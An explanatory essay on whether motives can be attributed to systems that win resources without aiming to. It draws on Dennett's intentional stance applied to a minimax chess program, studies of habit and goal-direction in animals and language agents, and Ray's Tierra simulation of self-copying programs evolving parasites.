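# Can motives be attributed to an AI system that wins resources without aiming to?

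## What it means to say that a machine has a motive

A motive is a desire or aim that, together with beliefs, explains why a system did one thing rather than another. A thief who breaks into a gardener's shed wants the tools, or the money they would bring, and believes he will find them there. That desire and belief explain why he breaks in when he could walk past. A weed that takes light from the gardener's lettuces also gains at the gardener's expense, but it has no motive, because it has no alternative to turn down and its growth can be explained by soil, water and sunlight without mentioning wishes.

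Computer programs also take memory, computing power, money and customers from others, and people often describe them as they would describe a thief, saying that a program "wanted" the queen, the server or the market. This is mostly harmless shorthand until someone relies on it to predict what the program will do next or to decide how to stop it. The threat of prison, for example, may deter a thief but has no effect on a weed, which takes resources without aiming to.

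A goal is a state of affairs that would count as success, such as the tools being in the thief's van. It can belong to someone outside the system, as a thermostat's goal of a room at 20 degrees belongs to whoever set the dial. An aim is a goal that the system itself represents and acts to achieve. An instrumental goal is something a system seeks because it helps to achieve another goal, as the thief wants a crowbar only to get past the lock.

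Instrumental goals can bring systems into conflict even when their final goals are compatible. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of objections to the argument that AI threatens human survival, Grace (2022) imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Both could be satisfied if everything were a red cube, but they would still come into conflict if both projects might fail for lack of energy. We can therefore infer little from a struggle over a resource about what the parties ultimately want, or whether they want anything.

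### Three senses of "wants"

Someone who says that a chess program wants the opponent's queen may mean only that supposing it has this aim predicts its moves. This predictive sense of "wants" goes with what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees. A system is goal-directed to the degree that supposing it has a goal improves an observer's predictions of its behaviour. Some philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls interpretationists, think desire amounts to no more than this. On their view, a creature has a desire when its behaviour as a whole supports that interpretation, and no particular part inside it has to be the desire.

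In the representational sense, a system has a motive for X if some state inside it represents X and steers its actions towards X. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines a belief as a state that represents how things are, and a desire as one that represents how things are to be made. On his account, such a state is the cause of an act if the system would not have acted that way without it, and would have done so again with it in other similar circumstances. The thief's desire for tools meets both conditions. Without it he would have walked past the shed, and with it he would break into another shed on another dark evening. For List, successful prediction is evidence that such states exist, much as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence for gravity, whereas Dennett sometimes treated successful prediction as the definition of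 having such states.

There is reason to think that wanting requires more than behaviour. Critics of the simplest behavioural theories point out that if wanting were just a disposition to act so as to bring something about, a woman with a stutter would want to stutter. The usual fix is to add belief, so that wanting X means being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring X about. The Encyclopedia retells Dennis Stampe's counterexample to this version, in which a nervous tennis player doesn't want to double-fault but believes that serving in a certain way will make her do so, and the belief causes her to serve that way.

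In the felt sense, wanting tea is partly finding the thought of tea pleasant and its absence unpleasant. Pleasure-based theories hold that desire consists entirely of dispositions to such feelings. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an opposing account that identifies desire by its role, alongside belief, in producing action, whether or not it feels like anything. Debate about AI continues over whether anything can really want without feeling, but the other two senses do not depend on the answer.

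Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire fits none of the three neatly. He holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, so a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires. The Encyclopedia describes learning-based theories as the least plausible at first sight of those it covers. They are still relevant here because engineers train many machines by reward. Oddly, they also seem to imply that such a machine might lose its desires if its owners switched off its learning, even if it behaved exactly as before.

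### Four routes to success

An optimiser is anything that reliably brings about outcomes that rank high on some measure, by whatever process. The thief and the weed can both be optimisers, but they differ in how they succeed.

A deliberately successful optimiser succeeds by representing an outcome and choosing actions for its sake. A thief who plans a burglary does this when he considers ways of getting in and picks one, and if the door is bolted, he tries the window. An accidentally successful optimiser succeeds without representing the outcome as an aim. The word "accidental" is slightly unfortunate because it suggests a fluke, but here it covers selection and trained habit as well as luck.

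Selection is a process in which variants that do better are copied or kept more often, with or without anyone choosing them. Its results can look like cunning, as they do in some weeds. According to *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science*, hand weeding has favoured weeds that closely resemble the crop, including a barnyard grass that mimics rice. In India, farmers began growing a purple-leaved rice so that they could recognise the green wild rice in their fields and pull it out. *Interspecific Hybridization Is an Important Driving Force for Origin and Diversification* reports that within about twenty years the purple-leaf gene had spread so far among the weeds that farmers could no longer rely on leaf colour to tell them from the crop. Some weeds had picked up the gene by crossing with the crop, and those weeds survived the weeding without any understanding of the farmers' plan.

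Selection is blind when no one chooses which variants are copied. The rice field is a halfway case because the farmers chose which plants to pull, but their choices favoured the weeds they would most have liked to remove.

An animal can learn, within its own lifetime, to act without a goal in mind. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, distinguishes actions that an animal performs because it remembers and values their goal from habits, which a familiar cue triggers without the goal in mind. The standard way to tell them apart is the devaluation test. Experimenters teach a rat to press a lever for food pellets, then separately make the pellets repulsive by pairing them with an injection that sickens the rat. They then return the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers pellets, and count how often it presses. The rat presses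 less if it was pressing to get the pellets, but keeps pressing out of habit even if it would now refuse them.

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, ran a gentler version with 27 mice, which worked for a flavoured drink. One group had two days on the final training schedule and the other had seven. The groups had learned about equally well early in training. Before testing, each mouse had 45 minutes of free access either to the flavour it had been earning or to a different one. The briefly trained mice pressed much less when they had filled up on their own flavour. Which flavour they had drunk made no detectable difference to the overtrained mice. The researchers then changed the rules so that the drink arrived by itself every 20 seconds and each press restarted the clock. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others, so their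 habit now got them fewer drinks.

Luck needs the least explaining. A seed lands beside a leaking tap in a dry summer and becomes the tallest plant in the garden.

None of these three routes involves an aim, but they support quite different expectations about future wins. If seed from the mimicking grass is sown in another hand-weeded paddy, much of it should escape again, because the offspring inherit the trait that saved their parents. A habit keeps working for as long as the cue and the reward stay together. The seed by the tap passes on nothing that would help its offspring land by another tap. Luck is unreliable, so it produces optimisers only in a loose sense. An observer cannot tell from one win which of these is at work, and picking out winners afterwards can mislead. If a thousand programs trade shares at random, a few will have a very good year, but copying them will not produce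 another good year.

The routes also combine. Natural selection produced the brain that the thief plans with, and his planning is still real. So learning that selection or training built a system does not settle whether the system has aims.

### The machines in question

That point applies to reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The essay *Making the “stance” explicit* relays a warning from the researcher Alex Turner that training a program towards high reward does not by itself imply that reward is its goal, or that it has any goal at all. The result might be a planner, or it might equally be closer to a machine that Grace describes, which consists of a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". Such a machine could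 tidy a house reliably, but nobody should expect it to find a strange new way of tidying the house when the usual one fails.

A language model is a program that engineers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Developers usually train it further, often with reinforcement learning, to answer questions and carry out instructions. An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. The term now mostly means a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, use other programs and work through a task over many steps.

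Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Investigators looking for a motive turn to this text first because it can contain what reads like a statement of intent. It deserves some caution because it is itself an output of the system and may not include all the causes of an action.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of philosophical accounts imply that language agents can have beliefs and desires, partly because these agents store plain-English representations that their designers meant to work as beliefs and desires do in everyday psychology. The paper allows that philosophers who tie belief and desire to the internal structure of human minds may disagree. List considers the worry that a language model gives inconsistent answers to different prompts and so may have no stable states that count as beliefs. Following Levinstein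 and Herrmann, he answers that an accurate internal model of the world could be useful even for predicting text, so whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes towards a goal square, one step at a time, with the whole maze shown as text. Its steps were less often optimal in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that the agent was responding to the task and not to some quirk of layout. The researchers also used probes, which are small programs trained to read information out of a network's internal activity. With these they recovered a rough map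 of the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with it. This is evidence, though not conclusive, of wanting in the representational sense as well as the predictive one. The agent may not use this map to choose its moves; to show that it does, someone would have to alter the map and see the route change.

The same team tested for an instrumental goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal steps led towards it. Saying that the agent wants the key in order to open the door therefore predicts most of what it did. The remainder looks more like a habit of heading for keys, although the experiment does not establish what caused it.

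### Four questions for every case

Barnyard grass competes with rice for water, nutrients, space and sunlight, according to *Inter-Species Investigation of Biological Traits among Eight Echinochloa Species*. *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species* puts the possible loss of grain at up to 50 to 70 percent. Identifying what the parties competed for and who lost doesn't require a theory of motives. It helps to do this before asking about motives, because people easily mistake the size of a harm for evidence that something intended it.

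A system's success does not show which process produced it. Useful evidence includes how the system was built or trained, any record of which variants were copied, the contents of its internal states, and what happens on a second run from the same starting point. More than one process may be involved.

The most important test of a supposed motive is whether it correctly predicts what happens when circumstances change, since an aim and a habit can produce identical behaviour until then. If an overtrained mouse pressed its lever because it wanted the drink, it would stop when pressing delayed the drink, but it keeps pressing. The prediction has to come before the change, because with enough ingenuity one can find a motive to fit almost any behaviour afterwards.

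Even a prediction made in advance can miss a motive that exists or support one that doesn't. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that experimenters who devalue a reward too weakly will mistake goal-directed action for habit, because the subject still wants the reward and keeps working for it. In the case of the purple-leaved weeds, someone who supposed that the weeds wanted to escape the farmers would have correctly predicted that they would get round the colour test. But the population changed over some twenty years, while each green plant stayed green and was pulled up. Anyone who attributes a motive has to specify what has it and over what period, or they will mistake a slow process of selection for planning.

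Whether people act from habit or preference also depends on the circumstances. *The pull of the past* (Neal and colleagues, 2011) found that people with a habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate as much stale popcorn as fresh, but only when they were in a cinema. Even there, they ate much less of the stale popcorn when they used their non-dominant hand, according to a University of Southern California news release. Likewise, a finding that an AI agent has or lacks an aim holds for the conditions in which the agent was tested.

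Whether winning resources can be good for a machine depends partly on which sense of "wants" applies to it and partly on a theory of welfare. A thief gains something that matters to him. Drought is bad for a weed in the sense that the weed dies, but few people think this matters to the weed. On one family of theories, a being fares well whenever it gets what it desires. If those theories are right and some AI agents have desires in the representational sense, winning could be good for those agents even if they feel nothing. Someone who thinks that only felt experience can be good or bad for a being will reject that conclusion, even if they accept every fact about how the agent plans. The answer doesn't affect the standing of the losers. A farmer who loses half the rice crop to a weed is worse off whether or not the outcome is good for the weed.

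## A chess program: predicting a machine by what it wants

A chess program is easier to inspect than a thief, whose desire for the tools nobody can observe directly. Anyone who has the program's code can follow every step from the position on the board to the move. The program also does something like the thief's planning when it goes through possible actions, works out what each would lead to and picks one. If it ever makes sense to say that a machine without feelings wants something, it should make sense for a chess program.

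### How the program picks a move

Suppose the program is playing White in a position with six pieces. It has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and a pawn on f2. (Letters mark the columns, starting from White's left, and numbers mark the rows, starting from White's side.) Its human opponent has a king on g8, a knight on d5 and a pawn on e6. It is White's turn. The rook can take the knight, but the pawn on e6 could then take the rook.

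The program needs an evaluation score to compare positions. A very simple one is the total value of White's pieces minus the total value of Black's, using the traditional values (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight, 5 for a rook). White has 6 points here and Black has 4, so the score is +2. Checkmate has an enormous score, but neither side is close to it.

The program then builds a search tree, whose branches are the possible continuations. White has 15 legal moves, and Black has 14 replies to nearly all of them, which makes 203 sequences of one move by each side. The program plays out every sequence on an internal copy of the board and scores the final position. Let E(m, r) be the score after White's move m and Black's reply r. Low scores are good for Black, so the program assumes that Black will choose the reply with the lowest score. The value of m is therefore the minimum of E(m, r) over all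 Black's replies, and the program plays the move with the greatest value. Programmers call this rule minimax. A deeper search repeats the rule at every level, taking the maximum on White's turns and the minimum on Black's.

| White's move | Score straight away | Black's best reply | Score after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes knight | +5 | Pawn takes rook | 0 |
| Pawn moves two squares, to f4 | +2 | Knight takes pawn | +1 |
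| Any of the other 13 moves | +2 | No capture possible | +2 |

Taking the knight gives the best immediate score, but minimax ranks it last. Thirteen moves tie for first, so the program needs a way to break ties. If it tries the rook's moves first, starting with the corner square a1, and changes its choice only when it finds a higher score, it will play the rook to a1.

Looking one move further ahead would mean scoring roughly 3,000 sequences, and the number grows much faster in the middle of a normal game, when there are far more pieces on the board. Strong programs skip branches that cannot affect the result, and many use a trained neural network to evaluate positions. They still choose a move by comparing the positions their candidate moves lead to.

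### Three ways to predict the same move

Dennett (1971) used a chess computer in *Intentional Systems* to introduce three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what something will do. We can try each one on the position above.

A predictor who takes the physical stance works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. In principle she could trace the electrical signals through the chips and correctly predict the move, rook to a1. In practice a computer has far too many physical variables for anyone to do this. Only the physical stance can predict a malfunction, but Dennett observes that people mostly reserve it for simple breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer won't answer because nobody has plugged it in.

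From the design stance, she assumes that each part works as designed and reasons from the program. She could work through the 203 sequences with a pencil, or avoid that work by noticing that very few involve a capture. She too would predict rook to a1, because the tie-breaking rule is part of the design. Her prediction would fail if a memory fault corrupted the rook's value. The larger difficulty is complexity, since according to Dennett the best chess computers were already too complicated in 1971 for their own designers to predict this way.

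The intentional stance lets us predict the program's moves in a few seconds without reading its code. The procedure in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) is to treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and desire given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. The program ought to know the rules and where the pieces stand, and it ought to want to win and therefore to keep its rook. So we predict that it will leave the knight alone and won't push its pawn to a square where the knight can take it.

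The stance also leaves thirteen moves to choose from. The program has no notion of a useful square, so a good player who narrowed the choice further by expecting the rook to head for one would be overestimating it. The stance does better against a strong program in an ordinary position, where Dennett thinks perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit. *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) estimates that the stance can usually eliminate only ninety percent of the legal moves.

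The predictor's own ability sets another limit. She has to work out the best move herself, and today's programs play far better than any human, so she will often guess wrong. She can still be confident that the program won't give away a rook for nothing and that it will beat her.

The stance can also fail because the program is worse than the predictor supposes. Suppose a designer saves time by making the program stop its search after its own move. It now compares +5 with +2, takes the knight and loses the rook. The predictor may say that it wanted to keep the rook but didn't know about the pawn. Dennett notes that when a person does something odd, we likewise first suppose that he didn't hear or didn't see, and only later doubt that he is rational. This correction is reasonable if it improves her next prediction. If she concludes that the program never sees the opponent's replies, she will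 win many rooks, but she will have learned a fact about its design. Dennett says that as such corrections accumulate, intentional prediction becomes more cumbersome, until the predictor gives up the assumption of rationality and returns to the design stance.

The three stances are compatible. Dennett recommends the intentional stance for playing against the program, the design stance for improving it and the physical stance for repairing the machine.

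### When prediction is enough

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that observers can sometimes explain and predict a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He said this did not mean the system really had them, and that a chess program's opponent would make the same predictions whether the ascribed states were called beliefs or "Intentional whatnots".

By 1981 he was claiming much more. He wrote that to be a true believer is to be a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy", which means that the strategy must yield a great many predictions and that they must usually come true. The same condition covers desires, because the strategy ascribes beliefs and desires together. On this view, there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than being predictable in this way.

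A thing passes the test only if the stance helps us predict behaviour that we couldn't predict without it. Dennett's example of something that fails is the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would then stay put, but everyone already knew it would, and Dennett chose the belief and the desire to fit. With the chess program, the stance gives us predictions about millions of positions that nobody has seen before.

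Robert Nozick raised a more serious difficulty. Martians with vastly superior minds might predict everything humans do from physics alone and have no use for the intentional stance. It might then seem that humans have beliefs from one point of view and lack them from another. Dennett answers that an observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it would work is a matter of fact, and the Martians would be missing something objective. They might predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares, but they would not understand what he did unless they also saw that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

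The chess position supports this. A program with a different programming language, chip and search order would also leave the knight alone, and so would most human players. A Martian who traced the signals through each machine could predict every refusal without noticing that they had anything in common.

### Desires as patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett tries to say precisely what the Martian would miss. He uses pictures made of 900 black and white dots, in ten rows of ninety. In the basic picture, each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which produces five black bars. Dennett then adds different amounts of random error to the pictures.

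Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no answer. If only nine dots are wrong, sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes fewer bits. Ten bits are enough to locate each wrong dot, so the list takes about 90 bits, and the rule adds a little more. With a quarter of the dots wrong, a simple list of exceptions would be longer than the original, but an efficient code could still reduce the total to about 730 bits plus the rule. With half the dots wrong, the rule saves nothing.

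Dennett holds that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing every data point, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. A pattern can therefore be real even if it has exceptions, or if creatures with the wrong senses or interests can't see it.

Dennett imagines a chess player built inside John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off or stays off. These rules are the whole physics of the grid, so predictions from the physical stance are never wrong. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough arrangement of cells can carry out any computation, including playing chess. An observer who recognised the chess player could predict the grid by working out White's best move,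 instead of calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. Her prediction could be wrong, since the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break the machine. But it takes far less calculation, and Dennett thinks we make a similar saving whenever we predict that a person will duck if someone throws a brick at him.

On this view, saying that the chess program wants to keep its rook is a short way to describe a great many moves. Dennett argues that the desire is not only a convenient fiction, because whether such a short description is possible depends on how the data are arranged, not on the observer's wishes. Two people who see different patterns in the same data can both get rich by betting on what comes next, if they allow for their error rates. Astrologers have made money by selling their elaborate system of patterns to others, but nobody has made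 money by betting on it.

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that no one can find by cutting an object open, but physicists take it seriously because it summarises real forces. His "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, is just as well defined but useless. A desire is like a centre of gravity in that it helps to explain what happens.

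Dennett calls this position mild realism, and it lies between two stronger ones. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs were real only if the pattern in behaviour came from a matching pattern of structures in the brain. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a better pattern that would lead people to abandon talk of beliefs and desires, at least for scientific purposes. Dennett thinks the evidence does not yet support either claim. He accepts the awkward consequence of his own view that two interpretations of the same person might predict equally well overall and still disagree about a desire as serious as a wish to die, and that there might be no deeper fact to show which was right.

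### Thermostats

Dennett's criterion seems too generous. We can very reliably predict that a thermostat will turn off the boiler when it "believes" the room has reached the temperature it "wants". Dennett himself extends the strategy to clams and apple trees, which are "cautious" about concluding that it is spring.

Dennett rejects the answer that we don't need the stance for a thermostat because an engineer can understand the whole device. That answer would make having beliefs depend on how clever the observer is. He asks instead how much the device's states can be about. A thermostat's supposed beliefs concern a room and a boiler, but it has no concept of either. The same control unit could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other equipment. So its belief amounts to little more than that something is too high or too low.

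Suppose we give the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is probably cold in December, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to imagine the system working anywhere except in a heated building. Eventually only one interpretation of its internal states is practical, and then we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. Dennett finds no point at which real belief begins. There is an enormous difference of degree between a thermostat and a person.

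This is a reasonable reply, although it gives up on a sharp line. The chess program also remains an awkward case, because it easily passes the test for volume when the predictions concern chess, but its connection with everything else is as thin as the thermostat's. The same code could, unchanged, choose moves in a war game that had the same rules but used towers and horsemen in place of rooks and knights. In the 1971 paper, Dennett called the chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial" because, unlike any person or animal, it does nothing but play chess.

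### A machine that only looks things up

Other critics object that a system can behave in the right way without the right internal processes. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. Two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in whether their behaviour is intelligent. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a limited length. Whenever someone types a remark, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It might converse as well as an intelligent person for an hour, although it only looks up its replies.

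In a later chapter, Block makes a similar point about ordinary actions. The movements of someone throwing a ball might instead be a dance to shake off ants if they had a different mental cause.

For chess the equivalent would be a table that lists every position and the move the minimax program would make in it. A player following the table would leave the knight alone too. Similar tables exist for endings with up to seven pieces, built by programs that worked backwards from checkmate and stored the results. A table for the whole game would be impractical, since estimates of the number of legal positions run to more than 10 to the power of 40.

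Dennett offers material for a reply in *True Believers*, though he uses it to make a different point. Making a system only slightly more capable often increases its internal complexity by orders of magnitude, so any real system whose behaviour the stance predicts extensively must have a compact way of generating that behaviour. A giant table that can play a whole game of chess or talk freely about anything is possible in principle, but nobody will ever meet one, so good behaviour remains decent evidence of something more than lookup.

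That deals with the practical worry, but Block's distinction still matters, as a small experiment on the program shows. If someone lowers the value of a rook in the code from 5 to 2, the starting score becomes –1. Taking the knight and losing the rook now leads to a score of 0, while the thirteen quiet moves keep it at –1, so the program takes the knight. Changing one number has changed the program's behaviour here and in many other positions, always in the way we would expect if it valued rooks less. The table contains no such number, so someone would have to rewrite its entries one by one to get the same effect.

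The stance works equally well on the table and the program, so both want to keep the rook in the predictive sense. Only the program wants this in the representational sense, because it has a state that ranks outcomes. That state meets List's two conditions for causing an act, since the refusal disappears without it and recurs with it in similar positions. Any planning behind the table took place earlier, in whatever computed its entries.

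### Useful, but true?

Useful descriptions can be false. Engineers use Newton's mechanics for most purposes although Einstein's is more accurate, and economists get results by pretending that buyers and sellers are perfectly informed. Perhaps saying that a chess program has desires is also useful but false.

Dennett accepts that the intentional stance idealises, but he thinks that scientists constantly trade accuracy for ease of calculation and that the resulting patterns can still be real. List treats successful prediction only as evidence of agency, comparing it to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself.

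List's version is easier to accept because it allows for mistakes in both directions, but a warning in *Intentional Systems* applies to it. An intentional prediction doesn't assume any particular account of how the system works, so its success cannot confirm one. An opponent who correctly predicts that the rook will stay where it is does not learn from this whether the program uses a search tree or a lookup table. *True Believers* likewise distinguishes patterns in behaviour from patterns in the brain. Dennett considered it beyond doubt that there is a real pattern in behaviour, and thought there were good but not overwhelming reasons to believe that a matching pattern exists in the brain.

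Even after a successful prediction, there is still a mechanism to explain. Dennett said that anyone who explains behaviour by mentioning messages, commands or desires takes out a "loan of intelligence", because the explanation assumes something clever enough to read the message or act on the desire. The theorist must eventually repay the loan by describing mechanisms that do the same work without being clever themselves. For the chess program, we can repay it in full, since "It wants to keep its rook" comes down to a stored value of 5, some subtraction and a rule about maxima and minima. This doesn't show that the program has no desire, though some people feel that it does. If a complete mechanical explanation were enough to show that, a complete neuroscience would show that humans have no desires either.

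### The criterion in 2025 and 2026

Few people can inspect a newer AI system this thoroughly, so philosophers who apply the criterion to such a system have to rely more on its behaviour. List argues that anyone who gives an intentional explanation assumes that the system has several options, somehow evaluates them against a goal, and chooses on that basis. Such explanations suit the questions people ask after an accident, such as why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction when it could have. The minimax program fits this description almost literally, since it lists its options and gives each a number.

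List also answers the complaint that an AI system is really just an algorithm. One can describe a computer as electricity flowing through microchips or as running an application, and the first description doesn't make the second false. He asks which level of description better explains an action. If citing a system's goals is more informative than citing its low-level states, he counts those goals among the causes of what it does. He adds that people who want AI to be explainable have a reason to build systems that work this way.

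Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, is more cautious about what we can infer when people talk about a machine's desires. In many experiments, participants see pictures of a robot and choose between a description in mental terms and one without them. Researchers often take a choice of the mental description as a sign of the intentional stance. Datteri objects that the stance also includes the assumption that the robot will act rationally on its beliefs and desires, and that the questionnaires don't test whether participants assume this. A pedestrian might think that an approaching driverless car wants to avoid hurting her and still step back, because she doubts that it will act rationally on that desire.

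The second part is also harder to define. Datteri points out that Dennett declined to say what rationality is, and that without a definition the stance gives no precise predictions about a robot. This problem is easy to miss in chess, because the rules define winning and a strong player can usually tell a good move from a bad one. Household robots and conversations have no comparable standard, so two people who agree about what a machine wants may still expect it to behave differently. Later researchers have tried to make the idea more exact with numerical measures of goal-directedness.

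Datteri also describes a way to attribute rationality to a system without attributing desires to it, which the psychologist John Anderson called rational analysis. The analyst specifies a goal, models the environment, makes minimal assumptions about the system's computing limits, and derives the best behaviour. The analyst can then say that a thermostat's goal is to keep a room within a range of temperatures without implying that the thermostat desires it.

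List takes Dennett to be defining agency, while Datteri takes him to be an instrumentalist, who holds that an observer only treats a system as if it had beliefs and desires. Dennett ended *Real Patterns* by saying that his view was clearer than either label. The disagreement changes very little for the chess program, since all three can accept the same account of how it chooses its move.

### The four questions

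The two players compete for pieces and for the game, and whatever one wins, the other loses. When the program captures a rook, its opponent loses that rook whether or not the program has motives. Nothing outside the game changes hands unless the players have staked something on it.

The program wins by a narrow kind of planning, in which it chooses moves by comparing represented outcomes. The lost rook, for example, appears in the search tree as a position with a score. Evolution, by contrast, can build good rules into a creature without representing them anywhere, as when a bird's wing is shaped to suit aerodynamics that the bird knows nothing about. Other processes may have helped to build the program, since developers keep the versions that win more test games, and a trained evaluation network has something in common with a habit. But the program still chooses its moves by planning, so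 it is a deliberately successful optimiser by the definitions used here.

We can also use the supposed desire to predict the program's moves when the position changes. If we remove the pawn on e6, nothing protects the knight, and the program captures it for a score of +6. If we put the pawn on c6, where it protects the knight again, the program leaves the knight alone. A program that merely had a habit of not taking knights would leave the knight alone even when it was unprotected. But the motive doesn't help us predict anything beyond the board. An opponent can deter the program by guarding a knight, but not by threatening to unplug it, because nothing in the search tree represents the plug.

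The designers supplied the aim. If a programmer put a minus sign in front of the evaluation score, the program would play to lose, searching just as thoroughly. But the program plans for itself how to achieve its aim, as people do with aims they adopt from employers and parents. The aim's origin may therefore not be reason enough to say that it belongs to the designers, as one might say of a thermostat's. Unlike an employee, the program cannot weigh its aim against another or give it up.

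Whether winning is good for the program is much more doubtful. If a number in an evaluation function is enough for a desire, then on a desire-based theory of welfare, capturing a rook does the program a little good. Most people will find this hard to believe. They can avoid the conclusion by holding that welfare requires feeling, or richer desires with more connections to the world than a chess program has. John Searle held the stricter view that a computer without consciousness has no desires of its own.

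## Tierra: programs that compete for memory without aiming at anything

A chess program contains a number for the value of a rook, and that number explains much of what the program does. Programs can also win contests without containing such values. In Tierra, a system the biologist Thomas Ray built to watch evolution happen inside a computer, small programs that never compared one outcome with another took memory from each other by methods we would call theft if people used them.

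*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra and its first results. Ray wanted to study how life becomes diverse, not how it begins, so he wrote the first self-copying program himself and let random errors change the copies.

### How Tierra works

Tierra is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. Ray worried that evolving programs might spread like viruses if they ran directly on real machines, so he ran them inside a simulation, where they are only data and no more dangerous than a text file. The simulation also let him design a language that tolerates random changes. In ordinary machine code, almost any such change stops a program from working. Ray's language has only 32 instructions, and its programs locate places in memory by searching for short patterns of ones and zeros, so a program with an error quite often still does something.

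The memory, which Ray called the soup, usually holds 60,000 instructions. He began each run by placing a single program in it, the ancestor, which is 80 instructions long and does nothing except copy itself:

1. It searches for the pattern 1111, which marks its beginning, and the pattern 1110, which marks its end.
2. It subtracts one address from the other to get its own length.
3. It requests a free block of memory of that length.
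4. It runs its copying routine, which begins at the pattern 1100 and copies the program into the new block one instruction at a time.
5. It divides. The copy gets a simulated processor of its own, and the original returns to step 3.

A program can write only in its own block and in the block it is filling, but it can read and run any other program's code. Most of what happened later depends on this.

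A routine called the slicer gives each program in turn a short burst of processor time. Ray could choose how the length of the burst depended on the program's length. If every program gets the same number of steps, short programs have an advantage because they have less to copy. If the number of steps is proportional to length, the rule favours neither short programs nor long ones.

When the memory is about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs. New programs join the bottom of its queue, and it always removes the one at the top. A program can move up a place when it makes an error, and down a place when it succeeds at either of two hard instructions. Programs with many errors therefore tend to be removed early, but the chance of removal generally rises with age.

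The system also makes random errors. It flips about one bit in memory for every 10,000 instructions executed, and about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Some instructions also occasionally give the wrong result, so an instruction to add one may add two or nothing.

In Tierra, a program spreads if it gets itself copied often enough before the reaper removes it. Many other simulations of evolution instead copy whichever programs score well on a formula written by the experimenter. Ray wrote Tierra's rules for sharing time and clearing memory, but he did not choose which programs to copy, so this is blind selection.

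### What evolved

After about 400,000 instructions, the ancestor and its descendants numbered about 375 and had reached the reaper's threshold. Shorter copiers soon appeared. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest had 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

Some short programs could not copy themselves without help. Ray explains how a single flipped bit can produce one. If the flip changes the pattern at the start of a program's copying routine from 1100 to 1110, that pattern matches the one that marks the program's end. When the program searches for its end, it stops there, a little over halfway along. It measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only those, which do not include the copying routine.

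The resulting 45-instruction program still contains the command to run a copying routine, and the search for one generally extends 200 to 400 instructions. If an ancestor lies within that range, the short program uses the ancestor's routine to copy itself. Ray called it a parasite. It leaves its host's code intact, but it copies itself faster than the host does and takes up memory that the host's copies could have used. When hosts become scarce, most parasites have no copying routine within range. Their searches fail, the errors push them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. The two populations rise and fall in cycles, like those of predators and prey.

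Programs of length 79 then evolved, and some of them resisted the parasites. Ray tested this by placing one parasite between two resistant programs. The parasite multiplied a little and then died out, whereas in the same test with ancestors it survived indefinitely. In some runs, a parasite of length 51 got past the resistance. It was a direct descendant of the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions of unknown origin in place of one. Ray tested fourteen other parasites of length 51 against the resistant program, and none could invade.

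Another type of program, again 80 instructions long but with 19 differences from the ancestor, exploited the parasites. When a parasite runs this program's copying routine, control passes to a section that measures the host again and stores the host's location and length in the parasite's processor. Control never returns to the parasite's own code, and from then on its processor makes copies of the host. Ray called such programs hyper-parasites, and they drove the parasites to extinction.

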